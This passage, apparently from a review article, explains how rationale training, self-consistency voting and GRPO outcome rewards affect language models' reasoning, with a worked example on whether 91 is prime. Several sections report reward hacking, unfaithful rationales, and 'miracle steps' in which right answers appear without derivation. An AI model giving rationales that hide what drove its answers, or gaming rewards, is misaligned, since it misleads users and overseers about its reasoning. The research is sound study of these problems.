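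Phan and colleagues report that TRICE found "valid" rationales, meaning only that they ended in the right answer, for nearly all the training questions. They did not formally assess the reasoning, and they mention that some right answers came with wrong reasons. They also trained a separate model to write rationales from the question and the right answer. It mostly reproduced the original model's reasoning, including its mistakes, and then added the right answer at the end.

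### The same sum when the model answers

A trained model can also use several rationales to choose its answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample several rationales for a question and choose the most common answer, ignoring the arguments that led to it. The share of samples that reach an answer estimates p(a | q), the same sum over rationales that TRICE uses in training.

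For 91, a single sample gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and a majority of five samples does so 94 percent of the time. Several valid rationales can help a majority vote. Suppose a model's most probable rationale has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the wrong answer, while three sound ones have a probability of 0.2 each. Always writing the most probable rationale would give the wrong answer, but a vote over samples would usually give the right one, because the sound rationales have a combined probability of 0.6.

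Wang and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer among 40 sampled rationales raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the probability of the generated text lowered accuracy to 59.9 percent. More probable rationales already appear more often in the sample, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It also favours short texts, which generally have higher probabilities.

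The method relies on sound rationales agreeing with one another more often than unsound ones do. If most of a model's rationales missed the factor 7, drawing more of them would make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Voting also gives a rationale that uses the false rule about numbers ending in 1 the same weight as one that uses "7 × 13 = 91".

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) use the sum both in training and when the model answers questions about images. They train the model to write each rationale in proportion to its score, so it keeps several good rationales instead of settling on one. The score is the probability that a fine-tuned model gives to the question, rationale and answer together. They state that this method inherently prevents reward hacking, where a model scores well without solving the problem, but a false rule can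 also be probable text. In their tests, unrestricted training led to meaningless rationales, so they discard rationales that score too far below a reference rationale.

### Why an outcome reward can't separate sound from unsound

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so any two rationales that reach the same answer to a question get the same reward, whatever they contain. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a model writes a group of responses to each question. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable.

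For 91, the average reward in a large group is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every response that ends in "no" has an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, whether it gives the factors or the false rule, and every response that ends in "yes" has an advantage of −2.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards nevertheless favour sound reasoning. Let s be the share of rationales that are sound, α the probability that a sound one reaches the right answer, β the same probability for an unsound one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, they prove that the average advantages are:

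- sound rationales: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ
- unsound rationales: −s(α − β) / σ

If sound rationales reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, α is greater than β, and training favours sound rationales on average. For 91, s is 0.7, α is 1 and β is 1/3, so the average advantage is 0.5 for sound rationales and −1.17 for unsound ones. The −1.17 combines an advantage of −2 for the rationale that misses the factor 7 with one of 0.5 for the false rule. If training continues until the model's rationales match the weights in the table, unsound rationales fall from 30 to 12.5 percent of all rationales, but the false rule rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

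Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would strengthen the preference for sound reasoning. In this example, β instead rises from 1/3 to 1 because the only unsound rationale left reaches the right answer, so the preference disappears. They acknowledge that outcome rewards can reinforce wrong reasoning when it happens to give right answers.

Training on other questions can help, because the false rule also implies that 61 is not prime, and an outcome reward will penalise the model for that answer. Broad training can therefore remove a bad rule that often gives wrong answers, but not a bad argument that the model attaches to answers it already knows.

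The experiments by Wen and colleagues are consistent with both effects. According to a judge model, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily during training. But after 180 training steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, many responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined such flaws in a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained with an outcome reward. In a "miracle step", the right result appears without a derivation. For example, when the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, it made two failed guesses, then wrote down the right pair, checked it only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. In another kind of flaw, an invalid method gives the right answer by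 coincidence, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

Memory may explain many of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the model answer without a rationale, the right answer was among its 64 most probable ones for 83 percent of the problems where its rationale had contained a miracle step, compared with 63 percent of those where the rationale had other flaws. They describe this evidence as correlational. If the model recalled the answers, an outcome reward would have reinforced the recall as much as a real derivation.

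### Signals that could separate them

To distinguish between rationales that reach the same answer, training needs a signal that depends on the rationale. If a checker always accepted both sound rationales for 91 and always rejected the false rule, the sound rationales would have weights of 0.714 and 0.286, and the false rule would have a weight of 0. If the checker accepted the false rule one time in five, the rule's weight would still fall from 0.125 to 0.028.

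Mang and colleagues built a checker of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, designed to accept any valid method, and a smaller model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. Using this score instead of the outcome reward reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more steps that could go wrong. Gemini also judged the final solutions, so the rewards and the evaluation could share some mistakes, although human checks found no bias towards the new model.

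A checker can also compare a rationale with evidence outside the text. In one example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right option in a question about magnetic forces but claimed that two magnets attracted each other when the picture showed them repelling. An outcome reward would have reinforced this response, but the paper's review step gave it a negative score.

Rewarding only the steps can cause other problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters often contradicted itself when its reward ignored the final answer. A reward weighted 90 percent toward the steps and 10 percent toward the answer did better than an outcome reward, raising the score for valid reasoning from 0.40 to 0.60.

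Some training signals make rationales clearer without checking whether they are true. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, remove the answer from a rationale, then have a second model answer once from the remaining text alone and once with the question as well. The rationale earns a bonus if the two answers match, which comes close to rewarding unambiguous rationales. With an outcome reward alone, the score for matching answers fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding the bonus raised the score without reducing accuracy.

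A false rationale such as "91 is divisible by 3" would probably earn both this bonus and the outcome reward, so training would still reinforce it unless something also checked the division.

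## Does training on rationales help, and is variety good or bad?

STaR, TRICE and outcome rewards all train a model to write a rationale before its answer. A developer who has the right answers could instead train the model on those alone. Zelikman and colleagues' model scored 12.5 points lower on CommonsenseQA when trained this way than when trained with rationales, but rationales don't help with every kind of question.

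### Rationales or answers alone

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, made the comparison on 18 question sets, ranging from school arithmetic to sentiment, paraphrase and the senses of ambiguous words. For each set, they collected 20,000 training examples with rationales written by GPT-3.5, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-2-7B to write the rationale and the answer, and another to write only the answer. To test the models, they asked each one every question ten times and scored its most common answer.

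Training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 sets. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic sets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, and also helped with school science. One of the larger losses, 9.2 points, was on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Better training settings roughly halved that loss.

The content of the rationales seems to have caused the harm. When the researchers replaced the rationales on three of the sets with equally long strings of meaningless tokens, accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training. They also read 100 cases in which the model trained with rationales was wrong and the answer-only model was right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and merely restated the question in 23. In the other 2, the answer didn't fit the rationale. One question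 asked who wakes up late, Jeffrey or Hunter, if waking up late is why Jeffrey stays up later. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and followed that rationale to the wrong answer, "Hunter".

Some of the training rationales may have been bad too. GPT-3.5 had up to ten attempts at each question, and with two options, guessing would find the right answer at least once in ten attempts 99.9 percent of the time. GPT-4o rated 359 of the 360 sampled rationales helpful, but it had the right answers, and judge models are poor at detecting bad arguments for answers they have been told are right.

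Rationales helped more on sets where the answer-only model did badly. Zhu and colleagues fit a line to this relationship, but their printed formula lacks a minus sign. As it stands, it predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every set. With the sign restored, it is:

gain in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × (accuracy without rationales)

The predicted gain reaches zero at about 84 percent accuracy. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

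The researchers repeated the experiment on six of the sets with Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B. Rationales still harmed performance on some tasks for every model. However, the count of 11 in 18 comes from LLaMA-2-7B alone, and all four models date from 2023. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites several later studies in which models fine-tuned without chains of thought reasoned much worse or generalised poorly. These results are consistent with the gains in arithmetic, but they give no reason to expect that rationales help a model decide whether a review is favourable.

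### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Zhu and colleagues defined a model's confidence as the share of its ten responses to a question that gave the most common answer. If eight of ten responses to "Is 91 prime?" are "no", the confidence is 80 percent.

To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

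expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90 percent confidence and gets six right, then answers ten more with 50 percent confidence and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. A model that is right half the time and always 50 percent confident has an error of 0, so a low error doesn't require an accurate model.

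Training with rationales gave a lower error than answer-only training on 12 of the 18 sets. These are the averages for the five sets where calibration improved most, four of arithmetic and one of science:

| LLaMA-2-7B | Error without rationales | Error with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Answer-only training made the model badly overconfident on these sets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training keeps reducing the loss by raising the model's confidence in answers it already gets right. When the model must also predict a rationale, it has much more text to fit, so training is less likely to inflate its confidence in this way.

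Accuracy and calibration improved together, with a correlation of 0.97 across the sets. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but much of it follows from the definition of calibration error. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so when confidence stays the same, any rise in accuracy lowers the error by the same amount. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 50.9 points and the error fell by 54.4. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by only 3.5 points, and the rest of the drop in error came from answering more questions correctly.

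The correlation also held on the three other models, though with only six sets each, and the paper gives no count for them comparable to the 12 in 18. Calibration concerns the answers, not the rationales, so a model could be 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time while giving a false rationale every time.

### Several solutions to one problem

A developer who trains on rationales has to choose between more problems and more solutions per problem. Under the theory that treats rationales as latent, it does no harm for a model to have several valid ones, but the theory doesn't address whether they are worth including in a limited training set.

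In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-32B, each on only 50 long solutions by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and tested them on 256 competition problems. The version trained on five solutions to each of 10 problems was right 21.19 percent of the time. With two solutions to each of 25 problems, the score was 20.87 percent, and with one solution to each of 50, it was 19.29 percent. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers instead, all three versions scored between 33 and 34 percent. Training on fewer problems did no visible harm, but the experiment doesn't show that variety helped, because the researchers didn't select the five solutions for different methods.

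Du and colleagues also found that training on fifty solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as training on correct ones, giving a score of 21.21 percent. Training on solutions written by people with competition experience gave much lower scores, from 3.88 to 5.51 percent, although these volunteers had recorded their thinking in detail. The researchers conclude that the model learns a way of working through problems, which a solution can demonstrate even if its final answer is wrong. If so, better answers after such training are poor evidence that the training rationales were sound.

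Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, did select for different methods. To measure how much two solutions differ, they had a model summarise each in three to five steps, matched every step of the shorter summary to the step closest in meaning in the longer one, and averaged the distances between matched steps. The average is low when one solution only restates the other in more detail. Their pool had 1,600 problems with at least ten solutions each. For 58 percent of the problems, a judge model found that all the solutions used essentially the same strategy.

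The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 solutions, either one for each of 300 random problems or three dissimilar ones for each of 100 problems. The two resulting models were about equally accurate on a single attempt. On pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, the model trained on three solutions per problem was ahead by an average of 2.80 points over three sets of mathematics problems. The largest gain, 4.99 points, was on a competition with 30 problems, so it amounts to about one and a half problems.

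The researchers had also picked the 100 problems for the variety of their solutions, which makes it harder to say what caused the gain. Their results on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, help to separate the two choices:

| Training problems | Solutions for each problem | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random | One, random | 77.43% |
| 100 random | Three, random | 77.24% |
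| 100 random | Three, dissimilar | 77.43% |
| 100 with the most varied solutions | Three, random | 78.36% |
| 100 with the most varied solutions | Three, dissimilar | 79.29% |

On randomly chosen problems, training on three dissimilar solutions per problem worked exactly as well as training on one solution each for three times as many problems. Half of the overall gain of 1.86 points appeared when the researchers changed which problems they used but still chose the solutions at random. Problems that people or models can solve in several ways may simply be better training material. Training on the selected problems with one solution each would have tested this.

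With the total number of solutions held at 300, pass@16 was highest with three dissimilar solutions per problem and fell slightly with four and five. The lead over the model trained on one solution per problem remained after both models had the same reinforcement learning. Some of the solutions may have been wrong, because Ju and colleagues had no official answers for the training problems and checked only that the solutions were complete.

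### Repeating the same text

Some developers train a model repeatedly on a small set of solutions. Phan and colleagues' results with STaR suggested that a model trained this way can memorise a single rationale for each question. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found a drawback that appears only when the model is trained further.

Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7 percent of the test problems, on its own correct solutions. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. All three versions had the same number of training updates. Sheikh then continued training the same adapter on material unrelated to mathematics, using either a full pass through a set of everyday instructions or one of two short, harsh "stress tests" with a higher learning rate.

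| Training solutions | Correct before | After everyday instructions | After instruction stress test | After answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579, each seen about eight times | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| A new solution at each visit to the same 579 problems | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| 4,480, each seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

In the second row, the model that saw the same 579 problems but a new solution each time lost no accuracy, so the damage came from repeating the texts and not from the small number of problems. The effect had the same direction in every run of the experiment, though its size under the instruction stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. Five updates of further training on solutions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the model still had its reasoning ability.

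The new solutions came from the same model and may often have differed only in wording, so the experiment shows a benefit from varied text, but not necessarily from varied reasons. It also tested a skill the model already had. When Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before, the version with repeated solutions learned least. It got 37.9 percent correct, compared with 66.3 percent for the version that saw each solution once. In a mild later stage of unrelated training, however, the version with new solutions at each visit lost the most. Starting a new adapter instead of continuing the old one also protected the drilled mathematics model from the everyday instructions, so developers who do this face less risk.

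### Varied routes before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually follows this kind of fine-tuning, and it can only reinforce solutions that the model produces. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) asked whether fine-tuning on varied solutions prepares a model better for reinforcement learning. They call the sequence of reasoning steps in a solution its route.

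The main experiment used puzzles generated by programs that can also check the answers. The researchers used fixed rules to label the steps of each correct solution, for example as calculating, checking or trying a branch. They then turned the frequency and order of the labels into a list of numbers that served as the solution's fingerprint. They selected two sets of 50,000 solutions each from the same pool. For the diverse set, they grouped solutions with similar fingerprints and picked solutions within each group that were as far apart as possible. For the similar set, they took the solutions closest to the average fingerprint. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo3-7B on each set and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning, using GRPO with an outcome reward.

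The diverse version solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts than the similar version on kinds of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning. Both versions did train on these kinds of puzzle in the later reinforcement learning. Across all the test puzzles, the diverse version solved 1,133 that the similar version missed, and missed 53 that the similar version solved. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in either stage of training.

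The similar set was deliberately narrow, so the 16.9-point difference is between two extremes and isn't the gain a developer should expect over ordinary practice. Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with random selection and several other methods on three public collections of solutions, where it raised average scores by a relative 1.2 to 10.8 percent. They trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much the gains vary between training runs.

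Solutions with similar fingerprints may also come from fewer kinds of puzzle, so the model trained on diverse solutions may have seen more kinds of puzzle as well as more ways to solve them. This is less likely to explain the whole effect, because diversity also helped in a test that used only Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a program can replay every solution. With both training sets drawn from one pool, the model trained on diverse solutions solved 53.6 percent of new boards within 64 attempts, compared with 31.4 percent for the model trained on similar ones. Diverse selection still helped when a single model wrote all the solutions, raising the share of competition problems solved within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

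#### Why mixed success and failure matter

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on how GRPO learns. When a group's responses are all right or all wrong, none differs from the average reward, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the probability of at least one success and one failure is:

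P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Here p^G is the probability that every attempt succeeds, and (1 − p)^G is the probability that every attempt fails. For a hard problem with p = 0.02 and G = 8, the first is practically zero and the second is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, so the probability of a mixed group is about 0.15. When such a group contains one success, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful response has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If p were exactly 0, no group would contain a success to reinforce.

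Average accuracy can hide this difference. A model that always solved an easy problem and never solved a hard one would average 50 percent and never produce a mixed group. A model that solved the easy problem 96 percent of the time and the hard one 2 percent of the time would average 49 percent, but its groups of eight would be mixed 28 percent of the time on the easy problem and 15 percent on the hard one.

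Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern before reinforcement learning in a separate pair of OLMo3-7B models, each fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions. They gave each model eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems. The diverse version had mixed results on 35 problems (54.7 percent) and the similar version on 30 (46.9 percent), a difference of only five problems. The diverse version's average accuracy was slightly lower. In the main puzzle experiment, the diverse model also had mixed results more often than its counterpart before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a causal test would have to give both versions the same number of groups with mixed results and see whether the later advantage disappeared.

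The fingerprints are also only a rough guide to whether two solutions give different reasons. Trial division and the difference of squares would probably have similar fingerprints for 91, since each is a calculation followed by a conclusion. Two attempts at trial division could have quite different fingerprints if one included more checks.

### What outcome rewards do to the rationales

These experiments show that variety among solutions with verified answers can help a model solve more problems. The researchers scored the trained models on their answers, so the results do not show that the models' rationales are faithful. A model could solve more problems and still give rationales that leave out what led it to its answers.

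Several papers from 2026 examine rationales after training with outcome rewards, and most report that the rationales got worse in some way. According to *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), GRPO with an outcome reward made small reasoning models write more unfaithful steps in rationales that reached right answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. Training improved accuracy, but the share of responses with a correct rationale that matched the answer did not keep pace, and in the basic training condition it generally fell. More varied training data reduced the problem on images with misleading captions but did not eliminate it. The paper also reports that training could collapse onto shortcuts when the model got credit only for right answers that the rationale supported.

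Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, likewise argue that outcome rewards encourage overconfidence and spurious reasoning. Their method penalises unsupported steps and still gives credit for valid partial work when the final answer is wrong. They report fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy. They use "faithful" to mean that the steps have support, so improvement on this measure is closer to an improvement in soundness. Hase and Potts trained a model for a different purpose, to give explanations that predict its other answers.

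Basu and Chakraborty cite an experiment by Han and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with an outcome reward lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. But they also found that o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 depend strongly on their rationales, which they attribute to reinforcement learning.

Their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, data and developer. The DeepSeek models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as distilled versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller models on text written by R1. Du and colleagues describe this method as an alternative to reinforcement learning. If the study used these distilled models, their dependence on the rationale came most directly from imitating rationales. Basu and Chakraborty also found that models that depended more on their steps gave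 way more easily to a user's opinion, so more dependence is not always an improvement.

The measurements differ in what they count as a good rationale:

| Source | What it measured | Result with outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Right answers with sound reasoning, according to a judge model | Rose during training |
| *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* | Unfaithful steps in rationales for right answers | Became more common |
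| *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* | Rationales that were correct and matched the answer | Lagged behind accuracy, and generally fell in the basic condition |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether a second model reached the same answer with and without the question | Fell on 17 of 40 tasks |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Answers that changed after the deletion of a sentence | More common in models classed as trained by reinforcement learning |

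Some of these results are compatible. Suppose a model recalls that 91 is not prime and adds "7 × 13 = 91" afterwards. Its rationale is sound, but deleting it doesn't change the answer. If training with an outcome reward then leads the model to rely on the rule that numbers ending in 1 are never prime, deleting the rule may change the answer, so the model would depend more on its rationale even though the rationale is now false. Researchers would have to measure whether the rationale is sound and whether the answer depends on it, in the same model before and after training, to find out how often this happens.
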